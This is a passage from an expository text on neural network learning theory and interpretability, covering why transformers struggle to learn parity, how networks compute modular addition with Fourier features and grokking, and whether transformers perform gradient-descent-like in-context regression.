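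Chiang and Cholak published a two-layer design in 2022, but the signal marking each bit's position had to depend on the length of the whole input. A three-layer design by Kozachinskiy and Steifer removed that requirement, but every position had to attend to all the others, whereas most language models let a position attend only to earlier ones. Another two-layer design used hard attention, which selects positions instead of weighting them smoothly, so standard gradient methods couldn't train it.

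The 2026 design has four layers and avoids all these departures from normal practice. It uses the number of ones as an address. If the input contains 17 ones, the network attends to position 17, where the position signal includes a label for "odd". The first layer splits the input into interleaved parts, so that each part has few ones relative to the input's length. The other three layers find the address for each part and combine the parities.

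The four-layer construction requires very large numbers. One part of its position signal is the tenth power of the position, which is 10²⁰ at position 100. The construction proves that an ordinary transformer can express parity, but training from small random weights is unlikely to produce anything similar.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that one layer isn't enough. Their proof uses sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so every 100-bit input has sensitivity 100. For "more than half the bits are ones", a flip matters only when the number of ones is close to half, and the average sensitivity for 100 bits is about 8. Parity's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, but a one-layer transformer's can grow no faster than the square root of the length, apart from logarithmic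 factors.

### Why sensitive functions are hard to find

Sensitivity also helps to explain why training fails even when the network has enough layers to compute parity. When attention averages over n positions, flipping one bit typically changes the result by only about 1/n. The rest of the network has to turn that tiny change into the opposite answer. Layer normalization can amplify the change, because it divides the activations by their standard deviation, which can be very small. But a network that amplifies tiny differences between inputs is also sensitive to tiny changes in its weights.

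In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin showed that if a function's output is sensitive to its input bits, a transformer that computes it must be sensitive to its own parameters, so any minimum of the loss is sharp and isolated. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such a minimum or stay in it.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked how much of the space of possible weights computes sensitive functions. This is the measure of ease by which a single random neuron computed OR in 1 of 24 draws. Instead of the average sensitivity, they considered how many inputs have each level of sensitivity. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs with sensitivity zero once inputs are long enough. For length N, width D and L layers, it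 has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

of them. Parity has none. The weights that compute parity reliably at every length therefore make up a fraction of exactly zero of all possible weights, even though such weights exist.

This result assumes layer normalization without the small constant that programmers normally add to avoid dividing by zero. The conclusion is stronger with the constant, which puts a fixed limit on amplification. No setting of the weights can then compute, at all input lengths and with a fixed margin of confidence, any function whose output can change when a single bit is flipped.

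The theorem is too broad to predict what transformers learn on inputs of ordinary length. It also covers the feature "the first bit is 1", because flipping the first bit always changes the answer, so no input has sensitivity zero. Yet when Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 100 bits, all of them learned that feature perfectly. All of them learned majority too, while those trained on parity failed. The bound applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and nobody knows how long they must be. It also tells us nothing about narrow networks, since the exponent is positive only if the width exceeds ten times the number of layers, plus one.

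The measurements on untrained networks are more directly relevant. Kövér and colleagues drew 500 transformers with two to six layers for each of four common ways of choosing random weights. The great majority of inputs of length 100 had a sensitivity at or near zero. The architecture and its random weights therefore favor insensitive functions, because if we chose the answer to every input by a coin flip, the chance that at least one input had sensitivity zero would be only about 63%. This gives training on full parity a very poor starting point. It may also partly explain Nye and Saxe's failures, although their networks weren't transformers.

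### Testing the theories on trained transformers

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the behavior of trained transformers. They worked out whether each theory counts each of 19 tasks as easy or hard. They trained four-layer transformers of width 256 on inputs of 8 to 256 items, using up to 65,536 examples and five random seeds. They rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores 0% and a perfect network scores 100%. A task counted as learned if at least one run reached 90% at the largest size.

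| Task | Learned at 256 items? |
|---|---|
| Are at least half the bits ones? | yes |
| Parity of all bits | no |
| Parity of two fixed positions that the network must discover | yes, but rarely |
| Look up one item at a position named in the input | yes |
| Parity of two bits at positions named in the input | no |

On full parity, the networks couldn't fit their training data. With 8 bits there are only 256 possible inputs, so each appeared about 2,000 times on average during training. Yet the unscaled accuracy on the largest training set was only 49.7% to 59.1%. A transformer of this size can easily store 256 answers, so limited capacity can't explain the failure, which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to optimization.

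Networks could learn the parity of two hidden positions, as expected from the gradient argument, but at each size from 64 bits up, at most one of 25 runs succeeded. Every run lasted only 2,048 steps, so some of the failed runs may have ended on the kind of plateau that Barak and colleagues described.

Across all the tasks, the theories' predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than their predictions that it would be easy. One theory models transformers as shallow circuits of threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum with a cutoff. It rules out only 2 of the 19 tasks, and the networks failed at both. They learned 8 of the other 17. Altabaa and colleagues point out that a task is often called easy because a solution can be constructed by hand, but training isn't guaranteed to find that solution.

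A theory can also correctly predict that a task is hard, but for the wrong reason. Three of the theories class parity as hard because the idealized transformers they describe can't express it, although the hand-built designs prove that real transformers can. Altabaa and colleagues consider Hahn and Rofin's account closest to the mechanism, but it isn't a complete theory of learning. It applied to nine of the tasks and was right about six. It was wrong about the parity of two named positions, because only two of the bits affect the answer for any given choice of positions.

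Altabaa and colleagues also tested length generalization, meaning whether a network trained on short inputs also works on longer ones. Many constructions work for every length, so a network that had found one should pass. They trained networks with 27 combinations of model size and position signal on lengths of up to 32 and tested them on lengths of up to 256. Some networks passed on majority, but none passed on parity. Success on other tasks often depended on the position signal. For checking nested brackets of unlimited depth, the only network that passed was one seed of a combination with no explicit position signal. Theories of what transformers can express don't explain this dependence.

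### Is parity too artificial to matter?

The parity of 100 random bits may have no practical use, and deep learning works well on practical problems. Nye and Saxe called the contrast between this success and the difficulty of learning parity a puzzle. One answer they considered is that only some functions built from simple steps are easy to learn, and that practical tasks tend to be among them. Natural features do usually offer the partial credit that parity lacks. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if a single pixel changes, and an ear without a snout is already evidence of a dog.

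But parity does occur inside useful tasks. Each digit in the sum of two binary numbers is the parity (XOR) of two digits and a carry, and Altabaa and colleagues' transformers learned binary addition only for short numbers. Othello also contains parity, because a disc shows its original color only if it has been flipped an even number of times. Othello-GPT tracks the discs almost perfectly, so the objection is right that a parity inside a real task needn't be an obstacle. Othello-GPT probably succeeded because it had to predict a legal move after every turn, including early in the game when few discs had flipped. This gave it feedback on short parities long before it needed longer ones.

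The same idea works for parity itself. Suppose the network has to state the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each answer is the XOR of the previous answer and one new bit. If training supplies the correct earlier answers, then at the last of 30 steps the network has to find the right two among 59 values, the 30 bits and 29 earlier answers. There are 1,711 possible pairs, compared with a billion possible sets of bits. Language models that write out their reasoning can use intermediate answers in this way. In Altabaa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 (2025) failed on the parity of 128 bits when it had to answer immediately, but succeeded when it could reason first.

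Simpler terms in the target can also provide the steps. Abbe and Boix-Adserà discuss functions such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where each term adds one new variable to those before it. The first term makes x₁ correlate with the target on its own, and once the network has picked up x₁, the next term helps it to find x₂. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone offers no such staircase. They prove that gradient descent needs this property to learn such functions with a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs, provided that training treats all inputs alike.

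Changing the inputs can help even if the target stays the same, because different parities are uncorrelated only when the bits are evenly balanced. Suppose each bit is independently +1 with a probability of 90%, so that its average is 0.8, and the target is the parity of 10 bits. The covariance between the target and a single bit is then

0.8⁹ − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.05

if the bit is relevant, and exactly zero if it isn't. A few thousand examples are enough to tell the two apart. This suggests a curriculum that starts with unbalanced inputs and moves to balanced ones once the weights on the relevant bits have grown. For longer parities the imbalance has to be stronger. With 30 relevant bits, the covariance drops to about 0.0006 at 90% but is about 0.02 at 98%.

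None of these remedies adds neurons or layers. They change whether a network with part of the feature gets a better loss than a network with none of it, which is more useful to ask about a proposed feature than how few neurons could compute it. In an example unrelated to parity, Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether a particular connection appeared in a list of connections between points. The transformers failed when training scored only the final answer. The researchers then put the question before the list and also scored the transformer's judgment of whether each connection was the one in question. With the same architecture, at least one run succeeded at every size but one, where the best run reached 87%.

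## Modular addition: several possible algorithms, and the ones training finds

Training on parity mostly fails to find a solution. Networks do learn modular addition, and several algorithms would work, so researchers can study which one training finds. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p, written (a + b) mod p. With p = 12, this is the arithmetic of clock hours, where 10 + 5 = 3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score, and the network's answer is the c with the highest score.

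### A solution with three neurons

Let t = a + b. Since t is at most 2p − 2, the answer is either t or t − p, and the network only has to work out whether t has reached p. Three ReLU neurons can do this:

h₁ = ReLU(t), h₂ = ReLU(t − (p − 1)), h₃ = ReLU(t − p).

The difference h₂ − h₃ is 0 if t is below p and 1 otherwise, so the answer is

s = h₁ − p(h₂ − h₃).

The output layer can then give each c the score 2sc − c². This equals s² − (s − c)², so it is highest when c = s. An ordinary output layer can compute this score because it is a weighted sum of the three activations plus a bias of −c².

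For p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the sum t is 7 and the activations are 7, 3 and 2. This gives s = 7 − 5 × 1 = 2. The scores for c = 0 to 4 are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, so the answer is 2.

Three neurons are enough for any p. If training favored the solution with the fewest neurons, we would expect to find something like this.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found something else in a small transformer. It places the numbers on circles, as on a clock face, and adds their angles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/p, so counting from 0 to p goes around k times. The score for c is

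sum over several k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network doesn't have to check whether the sum has reached p, because adding full turns to an angle doesn't change its cosine.

For p = 5 and k = 1, the number 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is the same as 144°, the position of 2.

| Scores for 3 + 4 (mod 5) | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
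|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Circle with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Circles with k = 1 and k = 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second circle separates the correct answer from its neighbors. This matters more when p is large. For p = 113, with any single frequency, some wrong answers score only 0.0015 below the correct one. With all 56 distinct frequencies, every wrong answer scores 56.5 below it.

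### Fourier structure and ablations

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. Each number was an arbitrary symbol with its own learned vector, so nothing in the input showed that 3 lies between 2 and 4.

The researchers used a Fourier transform to split the weights into waves of different frequencies. The learned vectors contained only six frequencies with noticeable strength, whereas random vectors would contain all 56. The later layers used five of the six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of cosines at those five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

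Such a good fit could still be incidental, so the researchers also removed frequencies from the scores (ablation). Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except these five lowered the loss by 70%. Each key frequency corresponds to two directions in the neurons' activations, one for the sine and one for the cosine. Erasing these ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). The network therefore uses these features, and hardly anything else in that layer helps it.

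### Grokking

Early in training, before it learned this algorithm, the network answered all the training examples correctly but failed on most other pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

To see what happened during the delay, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorizing examples without using the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was already switching to the circular algorithm, although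 the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost the rest of its memorized solution.

Researchers can't use these measures to predict grokking, because calculating the measures for earlier stages of training requires knowing the finished network's key frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as typical of progress measures.

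The main driver of the switch seems to be weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularization. In a 2023 account by Varma and colleagues, which the same review summarizes, a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one. Both fit the training data, but the generalizing circuit needs smaller weights to do it, so weight decay favors it. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on too few examples.

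The strength of the weight decay also matters. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a tenth of the training examples random labels. Without weight decay, a two-layer network learned all the training labels, including the random ones, and got every test pair wrong. With moderate decay, it got the test pairs right and did not fit the random labels. With twice as much decay, it failed to learn. The same architecture and data can therefore produce a lookup table or Fourier features, depending on the weight decay.

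However, total weight size is an incomplete guide to the process. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found memorization followed by two stages of generalization, but the weights in their two-layer network kept growing while the test loss fell sharply. Meanwhile, weight decay was removing the weaker frequencies from each neuron. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, total weight size was already shrinking when the circular algorithm formed.

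### Clock and pizza

Adding angles requires multiplication, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Attention can multiply, since it scales one vector by a number that depends on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this ability by fixing the attention to always give both numbers the same weight, and trained the transformer with p = 59. The network still put the numbers on circles, but it combined them differently.

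Zhong and colleagues call the original method the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(x/2 − y/2) × (cos(x/2 + y/2), sin(x/2 + y/2)).

The midpoint's direction gives half the sum of the angles, apart from a possible half turn, so doubling it gives the answer. In our example, the midpoint between 3 (216°) and 4 (288°) is at 252°, and twice that is again 144°. The pairs 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 also give 2, and both their midpoints are at 72°, on the same line through the center. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines are the slices of the pizza.

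The midpoint's distance from the center depends on the difference between the numbers. For each frequency, the pizza's scores are therefore

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

while the clock's scores lack the first factor. If two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, their midpoint is close to the center and the scores hardly differ. Several circles with different frequencies can compensate, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. When the researchers kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with failures at particular differences between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

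To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks tended to learn the pizza when attention was mostly constant and the clock when it was mostly learned. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the clock, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. The pizza needs only additions and absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily. So ease of representation predicts well which circular method a network learns, but it doesn't predict that a network will use circles at all.

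### Why circles have a large margin

A network's margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of any wrong answer. Scaling up all the weights increases the margin without changing any answer, so a fair comparison fixes the total size of the weights. If training minimizes the usual loss plus a very small penalty on weight size, the best possible network is one with the largest margin for the total size of its weights.

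In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition networks with one hidden layer, no biases and the activation function x². They proved that in every such network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the maximum margin, each neuron contains a single frequency, and the neurons together cover all frequencies.

The reason for the single frequency is fairly simple. Each neuron has one list of weights for a, one for b and one for the outputs. Its average contribution to the correct answer's lead is, with the best phases, a sum over frequencies of

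(strength in a's weights) × (strength in b's weights) × (strength in the output weights).

The limit on weight size restricts the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.83, so the two products together give 71% of what a single frequency would. Different neurons still need different frequencies, because a single frequency can't keep all the wrong answers far from the correct one.

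Morwani and colleagues also built a lookup table with the same activation function, using two neurons for each pair of inputs. For p = 71 it needs 10,082 neurons, and for the same weight size its margin is only about a sixth of the maximum. (The networks they trained had 500 neurons, so they couldn't have contained this table anyway.)

The three-neuron solution needs very large weights to produce a small margin. With p = 113, the correct score exceeds the next-highest score by only 1, but some output weights are as large as 2 × 112 × 113 = 25,312. Even if we rescale the layers to minimize the total, the squares of all the weights and biases add up to about four billion. A Fourier network with x² neurons needs a total of only about 2,000 for the same margin. Weight decay therefore strongly favors the Fourier network, even though it uses many more neurons.

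This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the theorem doesn't cover networks with ReLUs and biases. The theorem also describes the best possible network, which gradient descent may not reach. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies, while the theorem requires all 56 for p = 113. Networks that met the theorem's assumptions matched it most closely, and their neurons had almost exactly one frequency each. Those assumptions include an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. In ReLU networks with an ordinary weight penalty, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's input weights, measured by squared strength.

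We can't rule out that training sometimes finds something like the three-neuron solution. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers that solved the task met their strict criterion for circles, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Some networks placed the numbers roughly along a line, in a rearranged order. The three-neuron solution also puts the numbers on a line, and it still works if we first multiply every number by the same nonzero factor modulo a prime p, which rearranges them. But the similar arrangement doesn't show that these networks use the same algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

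### How a neuron acquires its frequency

To explain why training discovers waves, Wang and colleagues start from the training data. If we fix a and let b run through all the numbers, the correct answers run through the same numbers, shifted by a. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. Early in training, when the weights are small, this allows each frequency in each neuron to grow almost independently of the others. Let u, v and w be a frequency's strengths in the weights for a, for b and for the outputs. If their phases are aligned,

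growth of u ≈ C × v × w − λ × u,

where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. The same holds for v and w with the letters exchanged.

The product makes a strong frequency grow disproportionately fast, so a frequency with a small initial lead comes to dominate. The decay term acts as a threshold, so neurons that start too weak shrink towards zero. He and colleagues found the same competition and compare it to a lottery, usually won by a frequency that random initialization made strong and well aligned. They assume that waves are the right description, whereas Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the data. Wang and colleagues also used their method to predict the frequencies for another operation, XOR, and found them in trained networks.

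This account explains why modular addition is much easier to learn than parity. One frequency already favors the correct answer over most wrong ones, so a partial solution lowers the loss. The three-neuron solution, by contrast, is probably hard to build up gradually, because the neurons h₂ and h₃ are useful mainly through the difference between them.

The weights also formed waves under a different training method, Neuron Pursuit, which solved the task in 35 iterations using neurons with x² activation (*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, 2025).

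### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. The two had seemed to show that networks can solve even a simple task in fundamentally different ways. The paper compares the shared algorithm with the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by several numbers can identify a whole number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

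A neuron that responds to a wave can supply this kind of information. With addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a ReLU neuron can fire on numbers whose remainder modulo 6 is 5, 0 or 1. With addition modulo 67, the wave's period is no longer a whole number, but the neuron still fires on a similar group of numbers near the wave's peaks. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and only the correct answer fits them all.

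McCracken and colleagues tested this on clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer, they could usually replace the neurons with pure waves without reducing accuracy. Later layers in transformers needed a more complicated formula that included waves in a + b.

Their theory also explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. For p = 113, four frequencies chosen at random have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct score more than 0.4 above every wrong one. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and the number used by trained networks with learned input vectors grew the same way. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned input vectors used all the frequencies, as the margin theorem predicts. Adding a second hidden layer or learned input vectors made networks use only a few, and McCracken and colleagues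 don't know why.

Their unification applies to which waves the neurons respond to and how the groups overlap. The clock and the pizza still differ in how a network combines its two inputs. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the pizza adds the input vectors, which is a linear step, while the clock requires an interaction such as multiplication.

### Three explanations of the middle layer

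Nanda and colleagues identified the waves entering and leaving the ReLU layer, but not how the ReLUs turn the incoming waves into the outgoing ones. They described the layer as multiplying sines and cosines. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of at most two sines or cosines, all of a single frequency, explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activations. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%.

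A later hypothesis proposed a mechanism for the multiplication, using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

For 3 and 4, this gives 49/4 − 1/4 = 12. ReLUs can approximate a square with straight segments, so the layer could compute two approximate squares and subtract one from the other.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a different mechanism in transformers with constant attention. Each neuron's input weights form a wave with some phase φ, and its output weights form a wave of the same frequency with a phase of 2φ. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. If A is the angle of a + b and C is the angle of c, the relevant identity is

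∫ ReLU(cos(A/2 + φ)) × cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A − C),

with the integral taken over a full circle. Each neuron supplies the height of one thin rectangle under this curve, and the output layer adds up the rectangles. The layer thus approximates an integral whose value is the score that the network needs. In the main network they studied, the approximation error was between 3% and 5% for the four key frequencies. The pattern was common but not universal. Among 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and 54 of those had roughly even phases.

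In the same work, the main network had constant attention, which should produce the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's scores and the pizza formula only 86%. The discrepancy came from weaker waves at twice each neuron's main frequency, which strengthen the correct answer when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the corresponding extra circles but thought they contributed little to the final predictions.

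He and colleagues then showed that the trained weights don't depend on the exact shape of the ReLU. They trained a network with p = 23, then replaced its activation function. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. A ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and when the phases are evenly spread, the x parts cancel across neurons. This leaves the |x| part, which is symmetric about zero and can be replaced by other symmetric functions. So the weights that approximate an integral with ReLUs would also work in a network that computed squares.

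All three explanations have the same features entering and leaving the layer, namely sines and cosines at the key frequencies. The ablations had tested directly whether the network uses these features. The revisions changed the account of how the neurons compute the output features from the input features, which the original tests couldn't settle. Replacing a neuron's activation with a formula shows that the formula gives nearly the right numbers, but a layer could pass this test whether it multiplied, subtracted squares or approximated an integral. A researcher who says a feature has been "reverse-engineered" may have shown where the network stores it and that the network uses it, without knowing how the network computes it.

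Yip and colleagues proposed a stricter test. If we understand a mechanism, we should be able to use the weights to prove a limit on its error without running the network on every input. Their explanation passed in part, because they could prove that the error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, but the actual error was 3% to 5%. They attribute the difference to partial cancellation between errors in neighboring rectangles, which they could not yet calculate efficiently.

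## Regression from examples in the prompt: can transformers run gradient descent, and do they learn to?

Linear regression is another task that several known algorithms can solve, and researchers have looked for those algorithms inside transformers. The prompt contains example pairs, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a new input, such as 3, and the network must predict the matching output. All the pairs in a prompt follow the same linear rule, but the rule changes from prompt to prompt. The network's weights stay fixed, so it has to work out each rule in its activations. Researchers call this in-context learning.

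*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced a widely used version of the task, in which each input x is a random vector of 20 numbers and the output is w · x for a random w. The textbook method, least squares, picks the w with the smallest total squared error. Transformers trained on such prompts predict about as well as least squares, but we can't tell from their accuracy alone how they compute their predictions.

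### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

An attention layer turns each item in a sequence into three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update an item, it takes the dot product of that item's query with every key and uses the results as weights in a sum of the values. (Ordinary transformers first apply a softmax to these weights, but linear attention doesn't.)

Now suppose we fit w to the examples by gradient descent on half the total squared error, ½ Σ (w · x_i − y_i)². The gradient is

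Σ (w · x_i − y_i) x_i.

If we start from w = 0, one step with learning rate η gives w = η Σ y_i x_i, so the prediction for a new input is

η Σ y_i (x_i · x_new).

Linear attention computes exactly this if the keys are the x_i, the values are the y_i and the query is x_new. The dot products compare x_new with templates, as in a curve detector, but the templates come from the prompt instead of the weights. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.2 and x_new = 3, the prediction is

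0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6.

This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's version, the layer also replaces each y_i in the prompt with the remaining error, y_i − w · x_i. The next layer can then take another gradient step, so a network with K layers can take K steps. In our example, every error is zero after the first step, so a second layer would leave the prediction at 6.

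### Why agreement on familiar prompts isn't enough

Least squares also predicts 6, because w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/(1² + 2²) = 2. A network that gives this answer could be taking one step, taking many steps or using the formula. The methods agree here only because the learning rate happens to suit these inputs. If we change the scale of the examples but keep the rule y = 2x and the new input 3, they come apart:

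| Examples | One step, η = 0.2 | Two steps, η = 0.2 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (0.5, 1), (1, 2) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 6 |
| (2, 4), (4, 8) | 24 | −48 | 6 |

Training minimizes the squared error, so any network that learns the task well approaches the best possible predictions for the prompts it trains on, whatever algorithm it uses. If least squares gives those predictions, the network's outputs will be close to those of least squares, which shows only that the network is accurate.

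*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) studies a linear-attention transformer that passes its output back through the same layer several times before answering. Training it with more passes moves it towards a general gradient-descent solver and improves its predictions on unfamiliar prompts, even though its error on familiar ones is already zero. To tell which algorithm a model has learned, researchers therefore need prompts on which the candidate algorithms give different answers, or evidence about the model's intermediate steps.

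### Linear attention learns gradient descent, then improves on it

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples, whose inputs were vectors of ten numbers between −1 and 1. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the learning rate that worked best across 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, the two methods made almost identical predictions, and their predictions changed in almost the same way when the new input changed.

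They then ran tests that a layer could fail even if its predictions were accurate. When they widened the range of the inputs, the layer's error grew as quickly as gradient descent's. Applying the trained layer repeatedly, with smaller steps, reduced the error at the same rate as repeated gradient descent. Finally, they corrected for a difference in scale and averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, and the averaged network had the same loss. This is strong evidence that the layer had learned the construction.

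Training, however, had found the best solution the architecture allowed. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for data of this kind, the single layer of linear attention with the lowest possible loss implements one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

With more layers, trained networks did better than the same number of plain gradient-descent steps. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because the learning rate has to be small enough for the widest direction and is then too small for the narrow ones. The trained networks behaved like a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also changes the inputs at each step:

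x_i ← (I − γXXᵀ) x_i,

where I is the identity matrix, the columns of X are the example inputs and γ is a small number. This shrinks the widest directions most and so evens out the spread. With a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, GD++ matched a five-layer network almost perfectly. But this time, averaging the trained and hand-built weights increased the loss, so the evidence came from outputs alone.

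In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) extracted such a rule from the weights of linear-attention networks trained to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. One attention head per layer was enough. After they removed small weights and grouped similar ones, the remaining matrices were nearly diagonal, and only three numbers changed from layer to layer. The resulting update rule is the same as GD++ when a single number is missing. It also reproduced the activations after every layer, with an average squared difference of at most about 0.0005 relative to the size of the matrix, and a match at every layer is much less likely to happen by accident than a match on the final answer.

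### Full transformers are faster than plain gradient descent

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied ordinary transformers with softmax attention. They proved that a transformer can express both gradient descent and an exact method for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They then trained transformers on eight-dimensional inputs and measured the average squared difference between each network's predictions and those of the textbook methods. They also fitted a linear function to each network's predictions and compared the w it implied with the w from each textbook method.

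A 16-layer transformer's predictions closely matched those of least squares, even with fewer than eight examples, when infinitely many choices of w fit the prompt exactly. In that case, least squares uses the shortest w that fits. But because the true w came from a normal distribution centered on zero, using the shortest w also gives the lowest expected error. When the researchers added noise to the examples, the best predictor became ridge regression with a particular penalty, and the transformer matched that instead.

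Smaller networks are more informative, because they can't reach the best predictions and different algorithms fall short in different ways. One-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

Probes could also recover Σ y_i x_i and the least-squares w from the activations, with Σ y_i x_i appearing in earlier layers. That order is expected, but gradient descent and least squares both need Σ y_i x_i, so finding it doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers didn't edit these quantities in the activations to see whether the predictions depended on them.

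Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the intermediate layers with the steps of two algorithms, gradient descent and an iterative form of Newton's method. Newton's method is easiest to see with one-dimensional inputs. Least squares has to divide by S = Σ x_i², and the method approximates m = 1/S using only multiplication and subtraction:

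m ← 2m − m²S.

In our example, S = 5. Starting from m = 0.1, Newton's method gives 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.199, approaching 1/5. The estimate falls short by 50%, 25%, 6.25% and then 0.4%, so each iteration squares the relative error. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 only halves the error at each step, so it needs eight steps to get within 0.4%. Each further Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to match it.

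Fu and colleagues used a 12-layer transformer with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. For each layer, they trained a new output layer on the activations, keeping the rest of the network fixed. They then found how many Newton iterations, and how many gradient-descent steps, gave errors most similar to those of the new output layer. Between layers 3 and 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient-descent steps grew exponentially with depth.

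A harder test used inputs with 100 times more variance in half of the directions than in the others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method. The transformer's twelve layers could hardly carry out 2,000 separate steps, so this is good evidence that it wasn't running plain gradient descent.

Fu and colleagues found the same steady progress when they compared the layers with BFGS, another fast method, so the result isn't evidence for Newton's method in particular. They claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, meaning one that corrects for how the error curves in different directions. Their hand-built transformer needs k + 8 layers for k Newton iterations, so with 12 layers it could run only four, and the trained network must have found something else. The contrast with von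 Oswald and colleagues is also smaller than it looks, because later work showed that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and converge as fast.

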